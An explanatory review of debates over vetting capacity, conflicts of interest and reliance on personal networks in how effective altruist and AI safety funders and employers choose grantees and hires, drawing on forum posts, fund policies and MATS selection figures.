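# Vetting Bottlenecks and Insular Gatekeeping in AI Safety: The Critics, the Defenders and the Evidence

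## What is meant by a vetting bottleneck

In early 2019 the effective altruism movement, a network of people and charities who try to do as much good as they can, had billions of dollars to give away and more capable job applicants than its organisations would hire. Yet few new organisations were starting up to use both. One explanation was a vetting bottleneck. Vetting means judging whether an applicant or project is good enough to fund, hire or admit. A bottleneck is the scarce input that limits growth, so adding more of the other inputs achieves little. According to this explanation, the movement had enough money and applicants but too few people with time to match them up.

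Funders and employers in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have often said that they lack the capacity to vet applicants. Critics answer that this shortage has become an excuse for choosing people through personal networks. Defenders reply that judging a stranger is slow and that a bad grant or hire can do damage.

Debates about effective altruist money also concern AI safety, because effective altruist funders paid for much of the field. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, says it began supporting AI safety in 2015. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh (2026) recalled that few others were making such grants when the fund he led opened in 2017.

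### The institutions and how they choose

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across many causes, including AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which Parikh led, made small and often speculative grants, many of them to individuals. EA Funds, which housed it, reports more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and the fund's closure in 2026. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund.

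The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, some of it for causes other than AI.

MATS is a training programme that places about 120 research fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For many people, it is a way into the field.

An application usually goes through a quick screen, then, if it passes, a closer look (a work test, an interview, a call to a referee), then a decision by someone with authority over the money or the place. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives unusually full figures for the summer 2026 cohort, for which 2,210 people completed an application. MATS used language models to screen out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and to grade the rest against rubrics. About 600 reached the last stage, where mentors reviewed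 and ranked the people who had applied to work with them, so nearly three in four applicants were never reviewed by a mentor. About 120 received offers. MATS also checks references late. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it asks everyone to name two referees at the outset but contacts the referees only for selected candidates in the second stage.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn or an adviser to the fund selects trusted individuals, called Speculators, who can approve quick grants. An application without a quick grant rarely enters the main round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators called Recommenders then study the field. There were twelve in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the S-Process, the fund's method for combining their views, each Recommender ranks the projects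 and the funder decides how much to defer to each Recommender. A round takes six to eight months.

### Vetting capacity and the two ways to be wrong

Vetting capacity is the number of hours competent evaluators have for vetting. It can be small relative to the amount of money involved. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, in mid-2020 the fund had five managers and ran three rounds a year with around 50 applications in each, or about 150 a year. The fund described its managers that year as volunteers.

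The word "competent" matters in that definition. One commenter in the 2019 debate thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with both judgement and subject knowledge, because a grantmaker (a person who decides, or advises on, which applications a funder pays for) often has to consult them before backing an ambitious project. If so, a funder could hire several more junior staff without increasing its capacity in proportion. Another commenter doubted this, because venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team.

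Suppose a fund has one evaluator with 40 hours to spend on 20 applications, and judging one properly takes eight hours. She can judge five properly and must glance at the other fifteen. She might accept an applicant who does poorly or causes harm, which is a false positive, or reject or never consider one who would have done well, which is a false negative and could easily happen among the fifteen. Her time is the bottleneck because doubling her hours would let her judge ten applications properly, while doubling the fund's money would not let her judge any more than five properly. Most of the disagreement in this field is about how evaluators should choose which applications to judge properly.

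One error is also easier to detect than the other. The fund will hear about the project that went badly because it paid for that project, but the one she passed over may never exist, so no one can count it.

A low acceptance rate does not prove that vetting is in short supply, though people on both sides sometimes treat it as proof. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, an account from inside the programme, reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while measures of the fellows' technical ability rose. A programme with many applicants and a fixed number of places would have to reject most of them even if it could spend a week assessing each one.

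### The 2019 post

*EA is vetting-constrained* (Alfrink, 2019), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, made vetting a subject in its own right. Toon Alfrink first published it anonymously. Asked why in the comments, he explained that he had ties to projects that needed money from the funders he was criticising. He did not expect a bad reaction, but he would have been taking the risk on other people's behalf. He later identified himself in the same thread, and *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) credits him by name.

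Alfrink argued that anyone who delegates a task needs a way to tell whether the other person can do it. Companies use hiring standards and performance reviews, academia relies on prestige and rough measures of quality, and markets reward whoever sells the most. Effective altruism's established organisations hired people directly and had grantmakers examine proposals. He estimated that 10 to 20 young organisations were ready to take on money and staff but were not getting funded, and said he personally knew at least five founders in that position.

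Alfrink offered two hypotheses. On the "high standards" hypothesis, grantmakers had concluded that the new organisations were not good enough and would do harm if funded, perhaps by reducing the prestige the movement needed to influence governments and universities. On the "vetting bottleneck" hypothesis, grantmakers were badly understaffed and could not establish in time whether the newcomers met the bar, so the safe course was to hold off or to fund an established organisation instead. The two look the same to a founder because they differ only in what the funder knows. He thought the truth was probably a mixture.

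Alfrink's evidence was mostly anecdotal. One start-up that wanted to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run future) was rejected after an interview and pressed the funder for a reason. The funder answered that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and would therefore "rely more on the strength and quality of references". Alfrink took this as a sign that grantmakers rely on prestige when they cannot assess the idea.

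Another start-up approached at least four funders, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, moved it to December, then to after the holidays, and had still not replied when Alfrink wrote in March. At some point it had told the founders that it lacked the capacity to review their application sufficiently.

Both start-ups are unnamed, and the person who described them sympathised with them. The first funder lacked knowledge, which more hours for the same staff would not have supplied, while the second lacked time. The second story also shows how a small shortage can spread. When three out of four funders defer to the same colleague, the outcome for all of them depends on that colleague's backlog, and the founders have in effect applied only once.

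Alfrink also quoted 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation close to the movement. It had named a lack of grantmakers able to vet projects as one reason large donors were not giving more, though it put a lack of qualified people to lead projects first. He added that EA Funds seemed to be paying out mostly to safe bets. A commenter pointed out that his link led to the August 2018 payouts and that the two rounds since then had included less established projects, a shift Alfrink had partly acknowledged in the post.

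Alfrink's most general argument needed no inside information. He wrote that he would be very surprised if every established organisation did better work with an extra dollar than every new one, yet funders allocated money as though that were true. This is a fair point about the pattern of funding, but it doesn't show whether funders were too busy to evaluate new organisations or set the bar too high, because either would produce the same pattern. He suspected that the bar was also too high.

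He wanted to scale up vetting and fund more organisations, which he expected would employ the people who could not find jobs. He described all of this as a personal impression and twice asked readers to prove him wrong. Some of the grantmakers who replied said that vetting was not quite what they were short of.

In another reply, a commenter pointed out that a funder's shortage of vetting depends on how high it sets its standards. The vetting it needs can range from none, if it has no standards, to more than it could ever do, if they are impossibly high. A funder that reports a bottleneck may therefore need either more evaluators or a lower bar, and the report alone does not show which. The commenter leaned towards the lower bar.

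### The applicant with twenty applications

Alfrink was partly responding to *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which a job-seeker published under a pseudonym in February 2019. In twelve months, this person had applied for 20 positions at or near effective altruist organisations and received no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th out of roughly 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications before finishing the degree. The applicant also knew several people with similar records who had applied for at least five such jobs and been turned down for all of them.

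The post lists every position with the hours it took, about 300 in total, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant guessed that searching for openings and looking into visas would roughly double the total. One research fellowship at Oxford took 50 hours and ended in rejection after a second work test. Two other applications took 32 hours each and included work trials. The applicant was paid for their time in only four of the 20 processes. The count of 20 needs some qualification because the applicant dropped out of three processes, one employer decided to hire nobody and another never replied.

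Readers took the account as proof that the movement's talk of a talent shortage was misleading. It is decent evidence for that but weaker evidence of a vetting bottleneck, because several of these employers examined the applicant at length, with tests, interviews and days of trial work, and then chose someone else. A commenter under Alfrink's post pointed out that funders had relied on references instead of examining his start-ups, whereas these employers had put great effort into evaluating someone with a highly prestigious CV and still rejected them. Hiring and grantmaking may have had different problems. Oddly, one of the jobs was evaluating grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisation behind several of the movement's early funding schemes. The applicant spent seven hours on that application and was rejected after the first interview.

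Alfrink's own project fits his thesis no better. He ran RAISE, which spent about two years building an online course in AI safety. According to *RAISE post-mortem*, he struggled to raise money, never had more than two months of funding ahead, and spent nearly all his time on overhead while others created the content. He stopped after an AI safety research organisation declined to continue its support and the Long-Term Future Fund refused a grant. When he asked what version of RAISE they would pay for, they replied roughly that they strongly shared the vision but that the core product was not coming together. They had judged the project on its merits, which is closer to "high standards" than to a lack of time to evaluate it.

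It is hard to say, even with hindsight, whether it was also a false negative. In November 2021 Alfrink added a note about a newer course from Cambridge with much the same aim. He thought it likely to succeed because it used existing readings, whereas RAISE had written its own. So the idea was apparently sound, but the funders may still have been right about RAISE's version of it.

### Three uses of the phrase

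People who talk about a vetting bottleneck may be doing any of three things, and much of the argument goes wrong because they do not say which.

Some people use the term to diagnose a shortage. The forum's topic page *Constraints on effective altruism* lists vetting among the resources in limited supply, along with talent, funding, entrepreneurship and tolerance for risk. Others doubt this diagnosis. Parikh, who had years of grantmaking experience by 2026, did not think that "evaluator hours" described the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He put more weight on the field's ability to notice and act on important considerations that others underrate.

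Others call for more evaluators. Alfrink did so in 2019. EA Funds made a similar call in 2026, when it announced its new fund with a full-time team and wrote that small, early-stage grants need many more funders, evaluators and organisations.

The remaining use is to justify favouring applicants whom the evaluator has met, or whom a trusted acquaintance will vouch for, on the grounds that anyone else would take too long to check. The reply to Alfrink's first start-up comes close to this in its appeal to references. Critics attack only this use, and they can do so while fully accepting that evaluators' time is short. The shortage means that a funder must judge some applicants quickly, but it doesn't make acquaintance the right quick method, since a short work test or a small trial grant might work instead.

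Alfrink proposed something like the trial grant when he returned to the thread in 2021 and again asked funders to train more grantmakers. He suggested that each grantmaker be allowed to make small exploratory grants alone, talk to the recipient after each short period, and stop paying if they lost faith in the project. He had recently applied to one of the movement's funds with an idea he gave a one-in-five chance, and was rejected without feedback. He wrote that perhaps people close to a grantmaker so often seemed to get funded because they could find out what the grantmaker wanted, and apologised in case that sounded cynical.

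## The objection to funding and hiring through personal networks

Alfrink only suspected that people close to grantmakers had an advantage. The fuller argument, which other critics have supplied in parts, is that evaluators have little time and so rely on people they know. This leads them to overlook good applicants they don't know and scrutinise their friends less. On this argument, the shortage of time doesn't justify the practice, because funders chose part of it.

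### The argument step by step

Both sides accept that grantmakers have little time. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) set out a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, which Habryka helped to manage. He explained in the comments that none of the fund's managers worked there full-time and that the whole group could realistically spend no more than an hour together on any one grant.

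Funders have been fairly open about relying on people they know. Habryka expected "a significant fraction" of the fund's grants to go to people or organisations it had a past relationship with. Open Philanthropy said it expected to find most of its giving opportunities through "proactive searching and networking". The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that build up the movement, wrote in a comment on *EA is vetting-constrained* that all of its grantees had come through its personal network until it held its first application round.

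An evaluator who favours acquaintances presumably rejects more good applicants in return for approving fewer weak ones, which could be a sensible trade. But if she also examines friends less strictly than strangers, she will approve some weak friends and lose part of that benefit. The critics' case is much stronger if relying on networks causes both kinds of error.

The critics' most contentious claim is that the shortage of vetting capacity is partly the funders' choice, since funders decide how many evaluators to have and how many must look at each grant. Habryka made a similar point when a commenter contrasted his fund with Open Philanthropy. He replied that EA Funds could also choose to use fewer evaluators per grant. The Meta Fund's first open round drew fewer applications than expected and left its manager with time to spare, so having too many applications can't explain why the fund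 had relied on its network. But the result is also awkward for the critics, because so few strangers applied.

The rest of the argument does not depend on this claim. If nobody chose the shortage, critics could not blame anyone for it, but personal acquaintance would still not be the right quick test.

### An excuse or a habit

The objection has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, evaluators could assess strangers but prefer their own circle, and use a shortage of time as an excuse. In the weak version, the shortage is real, but relying on personal networks reinforces itself. A grantmaker who funds people she knows meets more people like them, never develops a way of judging anyone else, and finds strangers just as slow to assess the next year.

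Alfrink held the weak version of the objection. He wrote that he did not mean to accuse anyone and that grantmaking sounded like one of the hardest jobs in the world. In *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, sawyer (2022) also held the weak version, calling personal connections "great" but wanting the movement to use them less. *The Discovery Problem: Why EA Can't Find What It Isn't Looking For*, a forum post from February 2026, blames the system and describes the people running it as good people with good intentions.

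A contributor to *Criticism thread what things should OpenPhil improve on* came closer to the strong version, writing that a sceptic might say Open Philanthropy gives its money to those with the most political access. On this view, solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is so hard that grantmakers end up trusting only people very close to them. But the contributor blamed community norms about conflicts of interest and the concentration of power at Open Philanthropy, and said that no specific individual was at fault. This is still the weak version of the objection, though the language is angrier. None of these four critics claims that funders are using the shortage as a pretext.

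If the existing evaluators are making excuses, adding more would not help much, because the new ones would presumably come from the same circle. If the habit is the problem, more evaluators could help, provided they also had some way to judge people they had never met.

### Group houses and closed funders

The fullest account of the practice is a September 2022 post by sawyer, who worked at BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk. The author warned that the post drew heavily on experience in that part of the movement.

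The post first listed funders that took no general applications, naming Open Philanthropy, Longview, the new Longtermism Fund and several smaller grantmakers. It also listed the 80,000 Hours job board as closed to unsolicited vacancies "due to resource constraints". It named several funders that were open to applicants, including EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The next day, a grant manager at the Center on Long-Term Risk replied that its fund did take applications and that more would be welcome. Another reader pointed out that the job board now accepted suggestions. In 2022, then, several funders took applications, but Open Philanthropy, the largest in the field, took no general ones.

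In the post, sawyer also objected to social ties between grantmakers and the people they fund, asking how many physicists live in a group house with the person who evaluates their grants at the National Science Foundation, or have a part-time job making grants to their colleagues. According to the post, both arrangements were common among people working at effective altruist organisations.

One well-documented case in AI is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy. The disclosure let outsiders see the connection, but they couldn't tell from it whether someone without those ties would have judged the grant as favorably.

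Sawyer was more confident about the harms: people find it harder to notice mistakes in the views of someone they like, and they hesitate to be rude about the mistakes they do notice. The post cited NegativeNuno, an account that a forum user had set up as a separate persona for giving critical feedback, as a sign of how strong that pressure was. Alfrink's decision to publish anonymously is another sign of it.

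Hiring through personal networks also becomes riskier with growth. An employer who hires a friend, or a second-degree connection (someone the employer does not know but a trusted acquaintance does), can quickly assume that the new person shares the organisation's values. If the employer builds the whole organisation around that assumption, it has no other safeguard when someone arrives who doesn't share those values. People can also abuse this trust, especially when a lot of money suddenly becomes available. The post also listed damage to the movement's diversity and reputation, and a tendency to equate belonging to the community with doing the work.

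All this shows less than it first appears to. The author, sawyer, was most sure that some level of reliance on personal connections is harmful, which hardly anyone would deny. But sawyer did not know what that level was or whether the movement had passed it, and admitted having no data comparing effective altruism to other communities. The line about physicists is memorable, but it was not based on a count.

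### What the replies changed

In David Manheim's experience with other philanthropies, most major philanthropy depended more on knowing powerful people than effective altruism did. Academic funders, he said, replaced personal connections with qualifications from elite institutions and unwritten training in how to appeal to reviewers. By contrast, an unknown person who posted something useful on the Effective Altruism Forum could often get attention and sometimes money. He added that his experience might not generalise.

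If Manheim is right, the movement is not unusually closed. It could still be too closed for its own purposes, and sawyer replied that people who claim to be doing something difficult and important should not be content to match everyone else. Both relied only on personal experience.

Chris Leong objected on grounds of risk. He thought sawyer undervalued value alignment, meaning that a recruit shares the aims and priorities of the organisation or its community. He also thought that organisations drift back towards being ordinary unless someone works to prevent it. He did not think satisfying critics was worth making more bad hires, and he thought the movement could wait until it had actually grown before accepting the downsides of relying less on relationships.

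In reply, sawyer argued that value alignment and personal connection are different things, and that people use personal connection, mostly successfully, to find value alignment. An employer could instead ask candidates to show that they cared about the mission. That should reduce the number of bad hires, sawyer argued, because it is better evidence than "my friend is friends with this person". As an example, the post had noted that sawyer already held effective altruist values when joining BERI but was not part of the community. A search among friends could therefore have missed the kind of person Leong wanted.

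Leong agreed with the distinction but thought community members also brought useful ways of thinking. According to sawyer, about half of that perceived similarity was shared jargon and ways of speaking. By then the two were arguing about how much weight to give membership, and neither had a way to measure how much it deserved. The distinction is still the most useful part of the exchange, because defenders must then show that knowing someone personally reveals shared values better than a direct test would.

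One reader, Guy Raveh, said he had applied to a programme that asked for a reference, preferably from someone the head organiser knew. The programme rejected him twice, though he could not tell whether this preference was the reason. The EA Funds form was milder, describing references from people involved in effective altruism as particularly useful, especially if the fund managers were likely to know their work. While sawyer thought this was a good middle ground, Raveh doubted that the softer wording would make much difference, since he expected evaluators to still favour applicants who had such a reference.

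The best evidence against sawyer came from the Future Fund, a large grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A commenter named Pablo pointed out that the fund had tried both an open call (a publicly advertised round open to anyone) and a scheme that let trusted people recommend grants, and that the recommenders had produced significantly better results. The fund had hoped the open call would reach people it had never heard of, such as technology founders who had read a book on existential risk, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in the field or in the movement. For grants, sawyer accepted this as evidence against the thesis.

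The strength of this evidence is less clear. The fund was judging its own grants within months of making them. An open call can also disappoint because applicants outside the network have weak projects, because the call didn't reach the right people, or because the evaluators found familiar proposals easier to like. The first explanation would justify relying on the network, while the third is close to the critics' complaint.

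### Conflicts of interest

A grantmaker has a conflict of interest when a private relationship could influence an official decision. The usual remedies are to disclose the relationship to colleagues or the public, or to recuse herself from the decision. Critics say AI safety grantmakers have disclosed too little and recused themselves too rarely.

In 2019 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, answering a reader's question, described how the fund handled conflicts of interest. Each manager entered a vote and a suggested sum for applications in a spreadsheet. A manager with a possible conflict described it in a comment on that application's row, and the others decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. A manager would probably have to withdraw if the applicant was a past or present romantic partner. If a manager shared a house with the applicant, the managers were hesitant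 and usually looked for outside opinions. They noted old friendships and former working relationships but still let the manager vote.

At that point the managers had no firm written definition of a conflict of interest, and they had always agreed with a colleague's own view on whether to withdraw. So in practice the check depended heavily on self-assessment, although any single manager could veto a grant.

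Habryka's February 2020 draft set rules for handling personal relationships. A current romantic relationship, one that had ended within the past year, or a close family tie was sufficient cause for recusal. Housemates and close friends had to be disclosed, and the draft suggested about four hours a month together as a test of close friendship. Ordinary friendships required neither disclosure nor recusal.

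Several commenters thought this too lax. One wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators. Ozzie Gooen suggested that one manager could deal with the applicant while another made the decision. Jonas Vollmer saw little downside to recusal, because the recused manager could still supply information and the others would have to investigate more carefully. Larks worried that recusal would achieve nothing if colleagues simply took the recused manager's word. He wanted other managers to research the application themselves, to avoid favouring people who were "in the community".

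Habryka replied that managers had too little time for strict recusal. Usually only one or two of them understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. In most cases one manager investigated the grant while the rest provided basic oversight. If that manager withdrew, nobody else had time to learn what they knew, and the grant was much less likely to be made. Strict recusal would therefore punish projects for building relationships with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know the projects they found exciting. He preferred to disclose the conflict, gather more outside references and still count the conflicted manager's vote.

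This answer is serious, but it is also the clearest example of what critics object to. The fund had too few evaluators to do without the one with a conflict of interest, so the shortage weakened its safeguard against favouritism as well as its search for applicants outside its network.

Open Philanthropy gave a reason other than lack of time. Ben Pace, another commenter, quoted its explanation of "hits-based giving", its practice of backing long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously. Open Philanthropy said it did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. It hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, and some of these specialists were friends with many of the best potential grantees. It accepted a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity because it thought avoiding such situations too strictly would be worse. A funder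 that reasons this way would keep using its connections even if it had all the evaluators it wanted.

Policies have since become stricter, at least on paper. Vollmer later published a beta version of EA Funds' internal policy that made recusal the default for grants involving a manager's close friends, housemates and close colleagues, as well as partners. A recused manager takes no part in the discussion or vote and loses access to the evaluation document, but can still offer an opinion as a referee would. If nobody else can evaluate the grant, the fund tries to pass it to another good grantmaker, and if that fails, it prefers an evaluation by a manager with a conflict to none. As of March 2025, EA Funds still told applicants to its Infrastructure Fund that managers with close ties to a potential recipient must recuse themselves.

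Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant relationships, including those with family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. The organisation's legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be telling the other approvers about the relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The organisation also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees.

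According to a participant's account of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, the fund's evaluators, called Recommenders, vote on one another's declared conflicts of interest at their first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the organisation but cannot otherwise discuss or fund it. This hurts the organisation less than it would at a funder with fewer independent evaluators, because the organisation's funding depends on the Recommenders who most want to fund it, and others can make up the difference.

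Wise (2023) pointed out in *COI policies for grantmakers* that rules written for ordinary workplaces fit this setting badly. They cover hiring a brother's company or dating a colleague, but not a grantmaker whose entire social circle sees her as a source of money. She thought grantmakers should disclose when an applicant is a friend or housemate, but need not always step aside. One programme, which she quoted without naming, let its grantmakers propose funding for friends, employees "and even yourself", subject to closer screening, and ruled out little except romantic partners. Practice evidently still varied a great deal in 2023.

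### Who finds out why

Personal connections may help an applicant even if the evaluator is fair. Suppose a fund rejects two equally good proposals. One applicant has lunch with a grantmaker the following week and learns that the budget was too large and the plan too vague. The other gets a two-line email. When both reapply, the first has a better proposal, and a fair evaluator will prefer it. After a few rounds, the evaluator may reasonably conclude that people in her network write better applications, which encourages her to keep relying on it.

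Many unsuccessful applicants say they learn little about why they were rejected. The founder of EA Romania, who wrote *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, went to the EA Infrastructure Fund's office hours at a London conference in 2022 to ask about an application and met many others with the same complaint. The fund's answer was polite but not very helpful. In *hamp's shortform*, a community builder described a rejection after almost a year of volunteering as "extremely demotivating". A part-time employee of EA Funds expressed sympathy and linked to notes on why grantmakers don't usually explain their decisions. In *Making it easier for decision-makers to give feedback*, an adviser to EA Funds recalled being desperate for feedback as a newcomer, after rejections that made no sense to her at the time.

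Grantmakers mostly answer that giving feedback takes a lot of time. Linch Zhang, who worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, argued that detailed comments are rarely worth that time, especially for rejected applicants. The fund's application numbers lend his view some support. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them. An hour of feedback for each of the other 615 would have taken one person about fifteen weeks of full-time work. A manager of the fund said it would love to give more feedback if it had roughly three times the capacity, but that faster decisions and more scrutiny of each grant were higher priorities.

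Evaluators may also have less feedback to pass on than applicants imagine. *Reflections on applications rejections and feedback* describes competitive selection as a search for some "safe and good enough people", with too little time to evaluate everyone fairly. Most rejected applications did not stand out. In other cases, the evaluator might have a vague doubt about the person that would sound judgemental in writing and that another evaluator might not share. If that is typical, the applicant at lunch gains less than in the example above. But it also means that evaluators reject many strangers without finding a fault in their work, and that an applicant they already know stands out more easily.

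One commenter advised unsuccessful applicants to stop worrying about the grantmaker's opinion and ask people in their own network, such as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, the leaders of their local group, or someone they knew at an effective altruist organisation. This is sensible advice for applicants who have such a network, but the people with the strongest complaint don't have one.

In *David Kristoffersson's quick takes*, Kristoffersson accepted that AI safety funders could not write to every applicant individually and asked them instead to publish statistics on how applications had scored. Applicants could then see where their proposals had fallen short without knowing anybody at the fund. They might still learn less than a friend of the funders would, but publishing the statistics would take far less work than writing 615 letters.

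### Ideas with no sponsor

*The Discovery Problem* extends the objection from people to ideas. It argues that effective altruists are very good at finding the best project within a cause they already recognise, but very bad at noticing other causes. New priorities reach the movement when a major funder takes a personal interest, when prestigious outsiders have already endorsed an idea, when someone refines an existing cause, or when a respected insider changes direction. All of these routes depend on money, prestige or closeness to people with power.

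An outsider with a new idea can post on the forum or apply to EA Funds. But the author thinks the movement has nobody whose job is to take a rough proposal from a stranger, develop it and bring it to a funder. So nobody able to act on the idea seriously considers it, even to reject it. The author cites Alfrink's bottleneck in support, but the argument implies that more vetting would not be enough, because extra evaluators who applied the same criteria would just reject the same unfamiliar proposals faster.

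AI safety is the main example. The author claims that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who was among the first to warn about advanced AI, would get nowhere if he posted his early essays on the forum today. The cause became a priority because Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley lent it prestige and major funders became convinced. The claim about Yudkowsky is a guess, and the author offers no way to check it.

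As a remedy, the author proposes paying people specifically to explore, giving them small, fast grants to hand out, and tolerating many failures. The author also wants "green-teaming", in which colleagues help make a fragile idea as strong as they can before they attack it.

A member of the forum's staff replied that the post was too confident, noting that unusual proposals had done well there, including one to eradicate the screwworm, a parasitic fly. A post on frog welfare was among the highest-rated of 2025, and EA Funds had paid one researcher for six months to work on extreme pain in humans. The author answered that such cases might be a tiny fraction of the total and cited another post's estimate that 89% of the movement's work on setting priorities compares options within a single cause.

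That figure shows where the effort goes, but not that anyone has missed a good idea. The author also counts more than 150 submissions to an Open Philanthropy contest in 2022 and nearly 1,000 to one run by the Future Fund, but few of them may have been worth funding. The author had a stake in the argument, having spent years on research outside the recognised causes, but left the details out of the post so that the argument would stand on its own, which gave readers no rejected idea to examine.

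A commenter asked who would pay for this exploration. The author thought it would take one or two funders, and conceded that persuading them meant using the top-down route the post had criticised.

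## The objection that academics and outsiders are shut out

An outsider with a good idea needs someone inside the field to take it up. Critics say evaluators often pass over capable people who don't belong to the effective altruist or rationalist communities, who lack a prestigious degree or employer, or who have made their careers in academia. These criteria exclude different people. A professor may have excellent credentials but know nobody on the hiring panel, while a student who has run a local effective altruism group for two years may know half the panel but have no credentials.

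### Community membership

Evaluators filter by membership when they count involvement in the community in an applicant's favour. Hiring through recommendations has much the same effect, even without a formal rule. In *Hiring non-EA Talent*, Nesic Skuratova (2024) objected to the more deliberate kind of filtering, arguing that asking recruits to know effective altruist ideas, or to show their commitment to them, shrinks a talent pool that is already too small.

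The most direct evidence comes from a small set of interviews in 2026. Two people trying to move into AI safety wanted to know how its organisations hire generalists, meaning people who run operations, build organisations and manage research rather than do it. They approached about 20 organisations, and 12 replied. By the time they published, they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. The findings therefore come from seven people, most of them at organisations that work on governance or on building up the field.

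Four of the seven said they most often hired through a personal connection, and two more implied it. Open hiring rounds often brought in few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field well enough. Some organisations took their research managers from past cohorts of fellows, and others moved researchers into management because they had nobody else. One respondent described operations teams that had no background in operations and whose work the organisation then had to correct.

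Yet most of the seven said they would prefer to bring outsiders into operations and programme jobs. Many of them are therefore hiring in a way they say they don't want, which looks more like a self-reinforcing habit than a pretext for excluding outsiders. The respondents disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without knowing the research, while another thought a newcomer could learn enough in weeks and that seniority mattered more. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, who picked up the background within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

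Readers disputed the findings for several reasons. One thought the field's preference for its own people was typical of a young community. In this reader's view, the interviewers had made the same mistake by asking only insiders about a problem that older industries might already have solved. The same reader doubted that the best candidates would want jobs that demand full commitment to a mission and depend on discretionary donations. If so, outsiders may be scarce because they don't apply.

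Another reader, who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand, didn't think newcomers could learn enough in weeks without a lot of mentoring. An organisation that hires someone who lacks the field's values or a grasp of its strategy may have to limit how far that person can rise. That might suit an accountant, but it would be awkward in most other roles, and another organisation might later hire the person for a job they would do badly. A third reader was puzzled by the reported shortage of senior people, because the career bootcamp this reader ran had relatively large numbers of them trying to get in.

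The interviewers were looking for such jobs themselves and acknowledged that this made them more likely to find a problem. They called their results directional. Seven interviewees are too few to show how common the practice is, but it is telling that they described it without much prompting and partly against their own stated preferences.

The interviews also suggest how a test of value alignment can turn into a test of vocabulary. An interviewer can't observe whether a candidate cares about the mission, so she has to infer it from how the candidate talks. Most of the committed people she has met use the field's terms and mention the same few authors, so she starts to treat the terms themselves as a sign of commitment. Suppose a hospital manager has read about the risks from AI, is badly worried, and wants to spend the rest of her career working on them. Because she describes the problem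 in ordinary words, she may seem less committed than a candidate who knows the terms but mainly wants a job.

The two interviewers distinguished alignment, or caring about the problem, from context, or what someone has learned about it. They thought hiring managers might mistake a lack of context for a lack of alignment, and that some fluent candidates might be performing alignment. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an earlier ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues also found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

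Employers who put alignment first have a reasonable answer to the general objection. They told the interviewers that they can teach a committed person the background, but that a lack of commitment is much harder to fix. Vocabulary is part of that background, though, so by their own reasoning they should ignore it when judging commitment. Other employers thought that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and career prospects had already shown enough commitment. For operations jobs, both groups relied mainly on work tests, which let outsiders show ability without knowing the jargon.

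Outsiders may still face difficulties after they are hired. An anonymous commenter on Transformer, an online publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, wrote that outsiders who don't share the belief in impending doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized" once they join. Another commenter agreed. Nobody can check these accounts, and neither commenter named an organisation.

Defenders also say that the complaint is out of date. Another reader of Transformer said that before ChatGPT, most people interested in AI safety were rationalists or effective altruists, so programmes recruited from those communities. This reader said most field-building organisations now look beyond them, such as BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and pays for advertising on LinkedIn. Advertising a course widens the pool of newcomers, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders get jobs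 afterwards. The seven respondents described falling back on people they knew when hiring.

### Elite credentials

An evaluator with little time can rely on another institution's judgement. *Identifying talent without credentialing in EA*, a forum post from March 2019, gives the example of an employer who offers a job to any software engineer who has had an offer from Google. The employer benefits from Google's hiring process without paying for it. Favouring graduates of elite universities works much the same way, except that the university made its judgement when the applicant was about 18.

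The author, a state university graduate, objected mainly that copying Google's hiring choices is costly, because an employer who does so has to compete with Google for every recruit. A programmer with good open-source contributions and no degree may be just as capable, and the author thought such contributions arguably predict performance better than a university's name. Even if these candidates were slightly weaker on average, far fewer employers would be competing for them.

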